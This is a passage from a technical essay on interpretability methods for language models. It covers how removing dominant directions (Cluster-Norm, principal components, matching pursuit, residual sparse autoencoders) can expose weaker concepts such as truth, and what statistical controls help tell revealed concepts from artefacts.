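If the clusters match the planted words, s is constant within each cluster. The term a·s·u is then the same for every pair in the cluster, so subtracting the means removes it, just as the ordinary normalisation removes e. Truth still varies within each cluster, so the subtraction does not remove it.

The averaging in step 1 is meant to keep truth from being removed. The truth term has opposite signs in the formulas for x⁺ and x⁻, so it cancels, leaving an average of q, and the clustering can't group pairs by truth. If k-means ran on the differences instead, it might group the pairs by truth, and step 3 would then delete the concept that the probe is meant to find.

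This protection requires that the averages contain no information about which answer is right. Laurito and colleagues list that assumption as a limitation but say it seems to hold in practice. It may fail for film reviews, because both texts contain the same review and the model has processed it before it reaches the answer. The average could encode whether the review is favourable. If that were the most prominent concept in the averages, the clusters would separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The right answer would then be the same throughout each cluster, and step 3 would delete the truth term and leave the distraction.

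### Subtracting cluster means and projecting them out

Cui and colleagues also remove what separates the clusters, but they project out whole directions, while Cluster-Norm centers each cluster at the origin. For the four groups at (±3, ±1), both operations leave every point at (0, 1) or (0, −1).

The two methods differ when u overlaps with the truth direction. Projecting out u then shrinks the truth signal, but subtracting cluster means leaves it at full size because the average truth value in each cluster is zero. Cluster-Norm avoids the loss by using each point's cluster, much like the nonlinear decoder in the earlier example.

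Projecting out the cluster means of the pair averages might also miss the distraction altogether. Those means differ along the direction that represents "Banana" or "Shed" itself, which belongs to q and has already cancelled in the differences between x⁺ and x⁻. The harmful direction, u, is absent from the averages. Cluster-Norm uses the averages only to group the pairs, and computes the means separately from the x⁺ and the x⁻, where u is present.

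Subtracting cluster means suits distractions with a few distinct values. If a distraction were spread evenly along a line and the algorithm cut it into two clusters, a quarter of its variance would remain. Correlation is still a problem. If s and t have a correlation of 0.8 in the four-group example, subtracting the cluster means leaves ±0.2 for 90% of the points and ±1.8 for the rest. The sign still gives t, but the gap between its two values shrinks from 2 to 0.4 for most points. The planted words and opinions were random, so these experiments do not test the effect of correlation.

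### What Cluster-Norm recovers

Laurito and colleagues ran most of their tests on Mistral-7B, using activations from its 24th layer. The table shows accuracy on the true sentiment of film reviews, with the ordinary normalisation first and Cluster-Norm second. The CCS figures are averages over 50 probes.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.56 → 0.77 |
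| Principal-component variant | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | 0.85 |

With random words, both methods went from near chance to roughly 0.8. Plots of the differences show why. PC1 separated the two words before Cluster-Norm and positive reviews from negative ones afterwards. The face photographs showed the same pattern.

The result for Alice's opinion is less clear. CCS improved by 21 points, but the principal-component variant hardly changed. The variant started at 0.68, so it had less to gain, but it stayed well below the supervised probe's 0.85. In Mistral-7B, few CCS probes had learned Alice's opinion even with the ordinary normalisation, and most were near chance. So her opinion was probably not the only thing that kept the probes from finding the sentiment.

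The results for five other models were broadly similar. Cluster-Norm usually helped, and it helped more with random words than with opinions. In Phi-2, the smallest of Microsoft's models in the test, it made the results with opinions worse. Cluster-Norm also tended to improve accuracy a little on prompts with no planted opinion, so part of the gain may not come from removing the distracting concept.

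The gap between Cluster-Norm and the supervised probe may come partly from the test data. Laurito and colleagues wanted a probe that works on new activations without clustering, so they applied only the ordinary normalisation there, which leaves the distraction in place. A probe along w outputs b·t + a·c·s, where c is the cosine between u and w. With a = 3 and b = 1, the distraction determines the sign whenever c is greater than 1/3. A supervised probe can avoid this by learning a direction perpendicular to u, but after Cluster-Norm an unsupervised method can no longer detect u in its training data, so its training does not steer the probe away from u.

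A second cause may be that truth also combines with the distraction. In Laurito and colleagues' analysis, one such term remains after a successful clustering. We can write it as k·s·t·z, where z is another direction. A probe along z would be right for every "Banana" prompt and wrong for every "Shed" prompt, so its accuracy would be 50%. If k is larger than b, z has more variance than w, and the principal-component variant will return z.

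### Whose knowledge the probe finds

Some distractions are not separate concepts. Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that described how "Professor Smith" answers questions carefully, without falling for common myths. These prompts raised the accuracy of unsupervised probes in Chinchilla, although the questions and facts were the same. A probe for the model's own knowledge should not depend on such an introduction.

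Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B with statements that included common misconceptions. The principal-component variant scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with the professor prompt, both with and without Cluster-Norm. CCS scored 0.66 and 0.76 with the ordinary normalisation, and 0.65 and 0.76 with Cluster-Norm. Every prompt within a test had the same introduction, so the clustering had nothing to separate. The introduction seems to change how the model represents truth itself, which subtraction cannot undo.

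Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to grow. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different people believe, and each person's beliefs are about as consistent under negation as the truth is. One of their experiments used prompts in which Alice avoided answering "company" because she disliked capitalism. The prompts left out her answer to the last question, but almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla still gave the answer she would have given. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this in Mistral-7B, where PC1 separated right answers from wrong ones even with Alice's bias in the prompt. They suspect that the smaller model represents her bias less prominently.

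### Twenty perpendicular probes

Burns argued that only a few concepts in a model would resemble truth in this way, so a researcher could list them and pick the right one with little extra information. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how many probes would fit. Roger used iterative nullspace projection without labels, training a CCS probe, then a second perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to 20.

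In UnifiedQA, with all data sets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Accuracy fell only slightly across all 20 probes. Roger concluded that many directions resemble truth and that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits of information, because combinations of these probes often work too.

Roger then projected out the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. After this single removal, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. The two results together match the fifth prediction, about a concept that many directions carry.

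Several readers objected to the interpretation. One pointed out that many noisy copies of a single signal produce the same pattern, as in the earlier example with 100 coordinates. Another generated artificial data with two informative dimensions, projected out the difference in means, and found that linear classifiers failed there too. The drop to 50% may therefore be due more to linear algebra than to language models. Roger agreed that the argument is not specific to neural networks, but replied that the drop is not guaranteed, because a few outliers can shift the means enough for a classifier to keep working.

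The theorem in *LEACE* about equal class means holds for any data, which supports the objection. Roger's second result is therefore weak evidence about how models store truth. The first result is more informative because it shows that CCS does not find the direction one would have to remove to erase truth.

One strong concept is enough to produce 20 accurate, perpendicular probes. Suppose that true and false statements lie at b and −b along one direction w, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. The squared cosines between w and 20 perpendicular probes add up to at most one, so all 20 can have a cosine of about 0.22 with w. A probe at that angle is 90% accurate if b is about 5.7σ. One of the researchers behind CCS replied to Roger with a similar explanation, that two well-separated clusters in a large space have many boundaries between them. On this view, it matters whether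 the 20 probes sort statements in the same way, which we can't tell from Roger's accuracy figures.

### The untrained baseline

Roger also measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random directions, which averaged 75% on some easy data sets. The scoring rule partly explains this, because it flips a probe's answers if they are wrong more than half the time. But if truth had little variance, a random direction would still score close to 50%, even with this flipping.

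With the noise spread over many directions, the expected accuracy of a random probe depends only on the share of the variance that truth accounts for in the differences:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√share) ÷ π

If truth accounts for 5% of the variance, the accuracy is 57%, and if it accounts for 50%, the accuracy is 75%. Roger's baseline therefore suggests that truth made up about half of the variance on the easiest data sets, where a method that looks for the dominant direction would almost certainly find it. Training still helped, and the reply to Roger noted that going from 75% to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five. But success on such data shows little about whether a method can find a weak concept when a stronger one is present.

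### Truth in later components

Schouten and Bloem found cases where a dominant direction that nobody had planted hides truth. They applied the principal-component variant to Llama-2-7B and checked later components as well as PC1. They read the activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. The last column shows their own method, explained below.

| Data | Token | PC1 | Best of PC2 to PC5 | Schouten and Bloem |
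|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Full stop | 0.56 | 0.94 (PC4) | 0.93 |
| Cities and countries | Full stop | 0.51 | 0.97 (PC2) | 0.99 |
| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 0.53 | 0.92 (PC2) | 0.93 |
| Causes and effects | Answer | 0.54 | 0.71 (PC2) | 0.53 |
| Entailment | Answer | 0.49 | 0.68 (PC2) | 0.50 |

Removing PC1 would make truth the new dominant direction in four of the five cases. Number comparisons would require removing three components. We don't know in advance how many components to remove, and removing one too many would delete the truth direction.

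Their method ranks directions by how strongly the two readings of a pair oppose each other. From the variance of the difference along a direction v, it subtracts the variances of the two members, which leaves

−2 × average of (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻)

Suppose that the two members of a pair vary independently along one direction, each with a standard deviation of 10, and that along another direction one member is always at 3 and the other at −3, in either order. The first direction contributes 200 to the variance of the differences and the second only 36, so PC1 lies along the first. The new score is 0 for the first direction and 18 for the second. Using this score removes distractions that have high variance but do not flip within a pair, without any clustering.

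This method can't remove a distracting concept that flips within each pair. On the questions about causes and effects, the top direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones, because the two choices often differed in both tone and correctness. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Alice's opinion also flips within each pair, so this method alone would probably not solve the problem that Cluster-Norm addresses. However, several directions with similarly high scores are a warning that the pairs may differ in more than one concept.

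### Newer tests with natural distractions

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied CCS to harmful and harmless statements in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One control replaced the word "not" with a meaningless string. Scores worsened only for the models that had consistently separated the two kinds of statement, which suggests that their probes depended on negation and not just on an extra word.

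A concept can also be easy to read from activations but impossible to find without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, although the word's presence is surely easy to read from the activations. Nothing in the task indicated that this was the concept to look for, and removing stronger concepts would not have changed that.

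Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including prompting the model and training probes on easier questions. They added one of three distractions to solutions of mathematics problems. A character's agreement with the solution lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 percentage points, extra punctuation by less than 5, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. This ordering fits the idea that more prominent distractions do more harm, but Canavan and colleagues inferred each distraction's prominence from the harm it did and did not measure its variance.

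They also used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly all the methods predicted leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of 128 or 256 principal components, which suggests that the later components contained information about accuracy that PC1 lacked. Canavan and colleagues also tried Cluster-Norm on some of their data and report that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

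## Searching what a sparse dictionary leaves unexplained

The methods so far remove the same directions from every activation, or at least from every activation in a cluster. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows finer removal because it identifies the few features active in each one. One can subtract only those features and search the remainder for more. The remainder is usually substantial, at 12 to 33% of the variance outside PC1 in the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained.

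### Matching pursuit

The classic algorithm for this is matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) writes it out for language model activations. Given a dictionary of unit vectors d₁, d₂, …, it sets the remainder r equal to the activation x and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the inner product of r with every feature, and pick the feature for which it is largest in absolute value.
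2. Add that inner product to the feature's coefficient.
3. Subtract the feature, multiplied by the inner product, from r.

The last step projects the chosen direction out of r, but only for this one activation.

Suppose two features, d₁ and d₂, have a cosine of 0.8 and x = 2d₁ + d₂. The inner products are 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 for d₁ and 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 for d₂. The first step therefore picks d₁ and gives it a coefficient of 2.8, which is too high because it includes the part of d₂ that points along d₁. The remainder is −0.8d₁ + d₂, and its inner product with d₂ is −0.64 + 1 = 0.36, about a third of the weak feature's true strength.

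In general, a weak feature keeps 1 − c² of its strength, where c is the cosine between the two directions. This is less than the √(1 − c²) in the second prediction, which would be 0.6 here. The remainder has length 0.6 but no longer points along d₂, so reading it along d₂ multiplies that length by another 0.6, leaving 0.36.

Further steps correct both coefficients. After the second step, the remainder has an inner product of −0.288 with d₁, so the third step lowers the strong feature's coefficient to 2.51. That leaves more for d₂, and so on:

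| Times each feature has been picked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature (true value 2) | 2.80 | 2.51 | 2.33 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| Weak feature (true value 1) | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The corrections to d₁ are all negative, so a version that allowed only positive steps would stop at 2.8 and 0.36. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a common variant, recomputes the coefficients of all the chosen features together after each pick, and gets 2 and 1 as soon as it has picked both features.

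An encoder that read each feature directly from x would get 2.8 and 2.6. If only d₁ were present, with strength 2, the encoder would get 2 and 1.6 and might report a weak feature that isn't there. Matching pursuit would subtract 2d₁ and leave nothing. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) argues that language models may pack features too densely for an ordinary SAE's encoder to read, and that repeated subtraction could recover some of them.

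*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recounts that no step of matching pursuit can increase the error, and that with enough steps it recovers everything the dictionary can represent. But this guarantee covers only how well x is rebuilt, not whether the right features are picked. Suppose the dictionary also contains a feature d₃ that points along the remainder after the first step. Its inner product with the remainder is 0.6, larger than the weak feature's 0.36, so the second step picks d₃ and the error falls to zero without the weak feature ever being picked.

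### Sparse autoencoders that subtract as they go

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built MP-SAE, an SAE that learns its dictionary in training and uses matching pursuit as its encoder. They had hierarchies of concepts in mind, such as "dog" and the breeds below it. Earlier work had found that a general concept's direction tends to be perpendicular to those of its subtypes, while the subtypes' directions overlap with each other.

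On artificial data with 20 concepts, nine of which were subtypes of three others, ordinary SAEs tilted the subtypes' features towards the general ones. MP-SAE recovered the relations between concepts, both within and across levels, as long as the subtypes did not overlap too much. In four image models, it also explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active features.

In one result, removal seems to expose a weaker concept. The model CLIP places images and captions in the same space. Ordinary SAEs trained on it mostly learned features that responded only to images or only to captions, while MP-SAE learned many that responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that MP-SAE's first steps subtract whatever is specific to images or to text, leaving the shared content. They did not test this explanation separately, for instance by removing the average difference between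 images and captions and then training an ordinary SAE.

For language models, the gains so far are mainly in reconstruction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that orthogonal matching pursuit lowered reconstruction error by 15 to 25% compared with the trained encoder, using the same dictionary. But *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that picking features one after another has not improved probes that use only a few features or reduced the mixing of general and specific concepts.

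*SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a reason. On artificial data with known features, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance as the features overlapped more, but recovered the true features less well. The same thing happens with d₃ in the example, where the algorithm uses an accidental overlap to reduce the error.

### How much of the error is missing concepts

If an SAE's error consisted mostly of concepts missing from its dictionary, that error would be a good place to look for weaker concepts. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error x − x̂ and tested it on new activations. The map explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A linear probe usually explained 70 to 95% of the variance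 in the error's squared length.

How well a linear map predicts an SAE's error from the activation can help show whether the dictionary is missing concepts. For the four groups at (±3, ±1), a dictionary with features only for the first coordinate leaves an error of (0, ±1), which is a linear function of the activation. More generally, a linear map can predict the error from missing concepts if their directions are roughly perpendicular to the ones the SAE has learned. The SAE's own mistakes, such as a wrong coefficient, depend on which features are active, so a linear map should predict them poorly.

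The effect of dictionary size fits this account. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the predictable part of the error was smaller for larger dictionaries, but the unpredictable part stayed almost constant. Engels and colleagues conclude that the missing concepts are mostly in the predictable part.

They then took one Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose error split about evenly between the two parts and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features scored about five points higher on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are smaller than one would expect if one part were mostly missing concepts and the other mostly mistakes.

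It also doesn't follow that half of the error is missing concepts, because noise confined to certain directions is just as predictable. Engels and colleagues tested their method for separating the sources of error by adding known amounts of noise to SAE reconstructions. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, but the same test failed on sums of random vectors.

Selecting features with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, reduced the total squared error by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model predicted more of that part, between 4 and 14%.

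The dictionary can also distort some of the concepts it leaves in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that if "labrador" occurs only when "dog" does, an optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature has to mix some of the labrador direction into that feature, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose that a quarter of dogs are labradors, that p is the direction for "dog" and q the one for "labrador", and that the coefficient is always 1. Using p alone as the "dog" feature leaves an average squared error of 0.25 per dog, while p + q/4 leaves about 0.19. Labradors then have an error of 0.75q and all other dogs have −0.25q. A search of this error would find a signal along q on every dog that isn't a labrador, although the original activations had none there.

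### Training a second dictionary on the error

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) searched an SAE's reconstruction error for concepts that are rare in general text. They kept the SAE fixed and trained a second one, with 1,024 features and about five active at a time, to predict the first one's error on specialised text. Adding the two outputs gives the new reconstruction. The table shows the share of variance explained before and after adding the second SAE.

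| Text | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.551 → 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 → 0.725 | 0.657 → 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 → 0.774 | 0.668 → 0.756 |

Qwen's loss on Russian text, measured with the reconstruction in place of the activation, fell from 4.72 to 2.06. All the scores on general text changed by less than 1%. So the first SAE's error contained a lot of structure specific to each kind of text, especially the kinds that SAE had seen little of.

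But the new features didn't have to be fitted to the error explicitly. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 randomly initialised features to the old dictionary and trained only those, the enlarged dictionary explained the same 0.774 of the variance on UN debates, with 64 active features instead of 61. This makes sense because the old features couldn't change, so the new ones could help only by fitting what the old ones left unexplained. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised the variance explained there to 0.850, but lowered its score on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. The main benefit of working on the error is that it leaves the first dictionary intact.

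Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the step until they had eight SAEs, each trained on what the earlier ones left unexplained. In Gemma 2 2B, the eight together left 0.5% of the variance unexplained, while a single SAE with the same total number of features left 5.2%. The eight SAEs' features were also more reproducible, with their best matches in other training runs having an average cosine of 0.58, compared with 0.27 for the single SAE.

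The later SAEs learned narrower features. In Pythia-160M, for example, one feature from the first SAE responded to programming words in general, while one from the last responded to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". The last SAE's feature is a finer version of the same grouping, like the second clustering of the newsgroup articles.

Better reconstruction did little to help find named concepts. Gadgil and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated texts by sentiment, programming language, news topic or human language. Its average accuracy over the four tasks was about 75% with the eight SAEs and 74% with the single large one, a difference well within the uncertainty. In a test of removing gender from a profession classifier, the eight SAEs did better on all four pairs of professions, but their best score was 0.066, where 1 means a complete repair.

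The same idea can be used to compare models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) fits a shared dictionary to the model under audit, then trains a second SAE on what that dictionary fails to reconstruct. This resembles alternative clustering, with the shared dictionary as the known view. Each new feature still needs an explanation and a check on fresh data. Given what Engels and colleagues found, some of these features may describe the shared dictionary's errors rather than anything specific to the model.

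### Features that are active on many tokens

SAEs are supposed to learn features that are rarely active, but some features fire on more than 10% of tokens, and a few on more than half. Researchers have often treated these dense features as a training fault and tried to suppress them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used removal to find out where these features come from.

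They trained an SAE on the 25th layer of Gemma 2 2B, projected the subspace spanned by its dense features out of the activations, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE learned dense features again. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

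So dense features depend on something in the activations, and SAE training alone does not produce them. The control matched the number of removed features but apparently not their variance, so removing any other subspace with as much variance might have had a similar effect. The experiment also can't show that each dense feature has a meaning.

Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that goes both ways along one line. Sun and colleagues sorted the features they could interpret into six roles:

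| Role | What the features track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context | Which of a text's main subjects the current passage is about |
| Uncertainty | How spread out the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" |
| PC1 | The first principal component |

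The uncertainty features lie in directions that have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. But removing one pair of these features changed how confident the predictions were, and the change was much smaller when the researchers held the final normalisation fixed. Such a direction can therefore affect confidence by changing the activation's length, which determines how much the final normalisation rescales it. Not all features in these directions affected confidence this way.

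The context features are a problem for anyone who wants to remove a dominant concept, because projecting out one of their directions would remove a different distinction from each text. In one text, a pair of these features seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from press conferences. Pushing the model along such a direction changed the topic of its output, and a second model could usually match the result to examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, the second model labeled 53 to 80% of cases unclear.

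Only one pair closely matched PC1, so dense features are not just the top principal components. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. They also warn that an SAE may find the right subspace but the wrong directions within it, because dense features are so often active together.

### Unstable features in a recurring subspace

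Repeated training runs can test whether an SAE's choice of directions is arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B recurred across runs with different random starting points.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the share of these rarely reappearing features only to about 8%.

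The unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

Over all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. Their result for the 50 most important features seems to contradict this, but the tiles that rebuild PC1 are concentrated among those features.

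The unstable features differed from run to run but together covered much the same part of the space. The leading directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as the other run's own leading directions did. However, subspaces this large would overlap a good deal by chance. Their effective dimension was 59 to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features.

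Gerasimov and colleagues show with artificial data how this instability can arise. They placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in one plane can replace each other, so many different sets of directions reconstruct the data about equally well. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in language models.

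In a search of the remainder, an unstable feature, one that fails to recur, may therefore still point to a real subspace. In the artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 hidden features by clustering the remainders of examples in which only one unstable feature was active. They left the search for individual features within such subspaces of a real language model to future work.

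## Telling a revealed concept from an artefact

Gerasimov and colleagues could check the features they recovered because they had planted them. With a real model, we don't know in advance which features the activations contain, and a clustering algorithm will return clusters from whatever is left after the dominant directions are removed, even if it is pure noise. For example, if k-means splits 1,000 points from a single bell curve into two clusters, it divides them near the mean. The means of the two halves are then 1.6 standard deviations apart, which a t-test puts at about 40 standard errors. This is not evidence of two real groups, because the algorithm chose the groups to be different.

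### Correlations that subtraction creates

Subtraction can also make unrelated signals look related. Take k independent signals with variance 1 and subtract their average from each. Every new signal has variance 1 − 1/k, and every pair has covariance −1/k, so the correlation of any pair is

−(1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k) = −1/(k − 1)

This is −0.5 for three signals and −0.11 for ten. The new signals always sum to zero, so when one is high, the others must be low on average.

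With 4,096 coordinates, the correlation is only −0.0002. The effect is much larger if the removed direction involves just a few coordinates, as it can with massive activations. If PC1 lay entirely in the two coordinates where LLaMA2-7B has its massive values, removing it would leave those coordinates' values on a single line, so their correlation would be exactly 1 or −1, even if they had been unrelated before.

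Projecting out a fixed direction doesn't create gaps between groups. A Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions) stays Gaussian after the projection. Gaps in the remaining data therefore come from something in the original data, though not necessarily a weaker concept.

### The dispute in brain imaging

Brain researchers have argued about correlations of this kind since 2009. They use functional MRI to record a signal related to blood oxygen at thousands of points in the brain, and look for regions whose signals rise and fall together. Many first apply global signal regression, which projects the brain-wide average out of the signal at every point. The average contains traces of heartbeat, breathing and head movement, but also of neural activity. A well-known 2005 study that used this step found two large networks whose signals fluctuated in opposite directions.

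In 2009, a paper led by Kevin Murphy showed that global signal regression forces negative correlations to appear, and advised against using it. Another, led by Michael Fox, confirmed the mathematics but found that the regression made the correlations match brain anatomy better. In their joint paper, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (2017), Murphy and Fox agree that the mathematics makes positive and negative values average to zero across the brain. The mathematics does not determine where the negative values appear or whether they recur from person to person, so only these patterns can be evidence about the brain.

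Independent measurements have helped more than further analysis of the same scans. Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain activity from 11 people during their scans for *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*. Global signal regression reduced the correlations that came from heart rate and breathing, and preserved those associated with electrical activity in two frequency bands. *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* reports negative correlations in three mammalian species without the regression, so the regression does not explain all negative correlations.

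### Removing top components from gene data

Geneticists have tested the removal of top components against known biology. Genes that work together tend to be active together, so researchers infer links between genes from correlations across tissue samples, but differences in sample quality also make genes correlate. In *Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues (2019) removed the top components from measurements of 5,000 genes in eight human tissues. They counted an inferred link as true if the two genes shared a known pathway.

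Removing the top components reduced the proportion of inferred links that were false in most tissues, though only moderately in lung. The proportion of true links that the methods missed did not fall, so the removal did not reveal true structure that had been hidden.

Parsana and colleagues also had a reason to expect the top components to be artefacts. They prove that if most genes have only a few links, real links affect too few genes to shape those components. They warn that removing the components may delete real biological effects when those effects involve many genes, as in a comparison of cancerous and normal tissue. Nobody has a comparable proof for language models, where PC1 sometimes contains information such as a token's position.

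### Null data and repeated runs

To check whether a remainder contains groups at all, one can compare it with data that have the same covariance but no clusters. The steps are:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the original activations.
2. Draw the same number of points from a Gaussian with that covariance.
3. Remove the dominant directions and cluster the rest with the same settings.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and count how often the clusters are as tight as the real ones.

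It matters that both the removal and the clustering are repeated on the null data, because the null data then contain any correlations that the removal creates. If the real clusters are no tighter than the null clusters, they are not evidence of separate groups.

The comparison can produce both false positives and false negatives. A concept spread evenly along a line would pass even though it has no groups, because cutting it in two reduces the variance more than cutting a bell curve does. Real groups can fail if their sizes are very unequal, as in the example at the end of this section.

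A second check is to repeat the clustering on new samples and with new random seeds, then score how well the runs agree. The score should correct for chance agreement, as the adjusted Rand index does. That index is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones. A result that changes from run to run may depend on a few points or on the order of two components with similar variance.

But a clustering can be stable even when the data contain no groups. K-means cuts an elongated Gaussian cloud across its long axis every time, and with 1,000 points per sample, two samples would disagree about only 2 or 3% of the points. Unstable results can still reflect real structure, since SAE features that fail to recur across training runs can lie in a subspace that does recur.

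### Controls on the removal

Removing any direction reduces the number of dimensions, which alone may change the clusters, so removing random directions is a useful control. If removing random directions gives the same new clusters, the choice of direction did not matter. Because they used this control, Haghighatkhah and colleagues did not attribute better word similarity to the removal of gender.

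The control should match the original removal in variance removed as well as in number of directions. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions holds 0.02% of the variance on average, so removing it barely changes the data. Sampling high-variance directions more often helps. But when PC1 holds 90% of the variance, all the directions perpendicular to it together hold only 10%, so a control that leaves PC1 in place can't remove as much variance as removing PC1 does.

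Another check is to vary how much is removed, either by changing the number of components or by shrinking a component in steps instead of deleting it. A grouping that appears at only one setting is suspect. Known cases can help choose the setting. *Coexpression patterns define epigenetic regulators associated with neurological dysfunction*, another genetics paper, compares two sets of genes at different settings: 2,000 random genes, which should be uncorrelated, and 80 genes for parts of the ribosome, which should be strongly correlated. Based on this comparison, it removes four components. In a language model, one could plant a weak concept in some of the texts and check which settings recover it.

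### Labels and descriptions

Labels provide more direct evidence if nobody used them to choose the directions, the number of clusters or any other setting. The clusters should be compared with those found before the removal, because the concept may already have been visible. As with a probe, a good match doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Probes also require an untrained baseline like Roger's.

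Labels are often unavailable for an unknown concept. Researchers may then have a language model describe the clusters or features and score the descriptions, as Delisle and Tan did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much such scores prove. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of randomised copy:

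- copies with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- copies randomised in the same way but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the models as they were before training

In many settings, features from the randomised copies scored about as well as features from the trained models. The gap was clearer in the smallest models than in the largest. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector scored near chance. An untrained network still gives each token a consistent input, so an SAE can learn a feature that responds to that token. The description "active on the word *under*" can then be accurate even though the network never learned the feature.

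Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models this number grew in later layers, while in randomised ones most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. A researcher who finds a describable cluster in a remainder should therefore run the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model, and check whether the cluster just collects occurrences of the same words. Clusters that also appear in the copy may be real groups in the text, but they are not evidence of what the model learned.

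### Interventions that use dormant pathways

An intervention can test whether a direction affects the model's output. Activation patching, which Huang and Hahn used on their blocks, replaces the activation's component along the direction with the component from another input. Even if the output changes to match the other input, the model may not store the concept there.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small counterexample. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The output is therefore x, and only the third value transmits it. The first value varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

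Suppose the input is 1, and we patch the component along (1, 1, 0) with its value from an input of 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch works even though neither of the two values it changed normally carries information from the input to the output. The first value differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the second.

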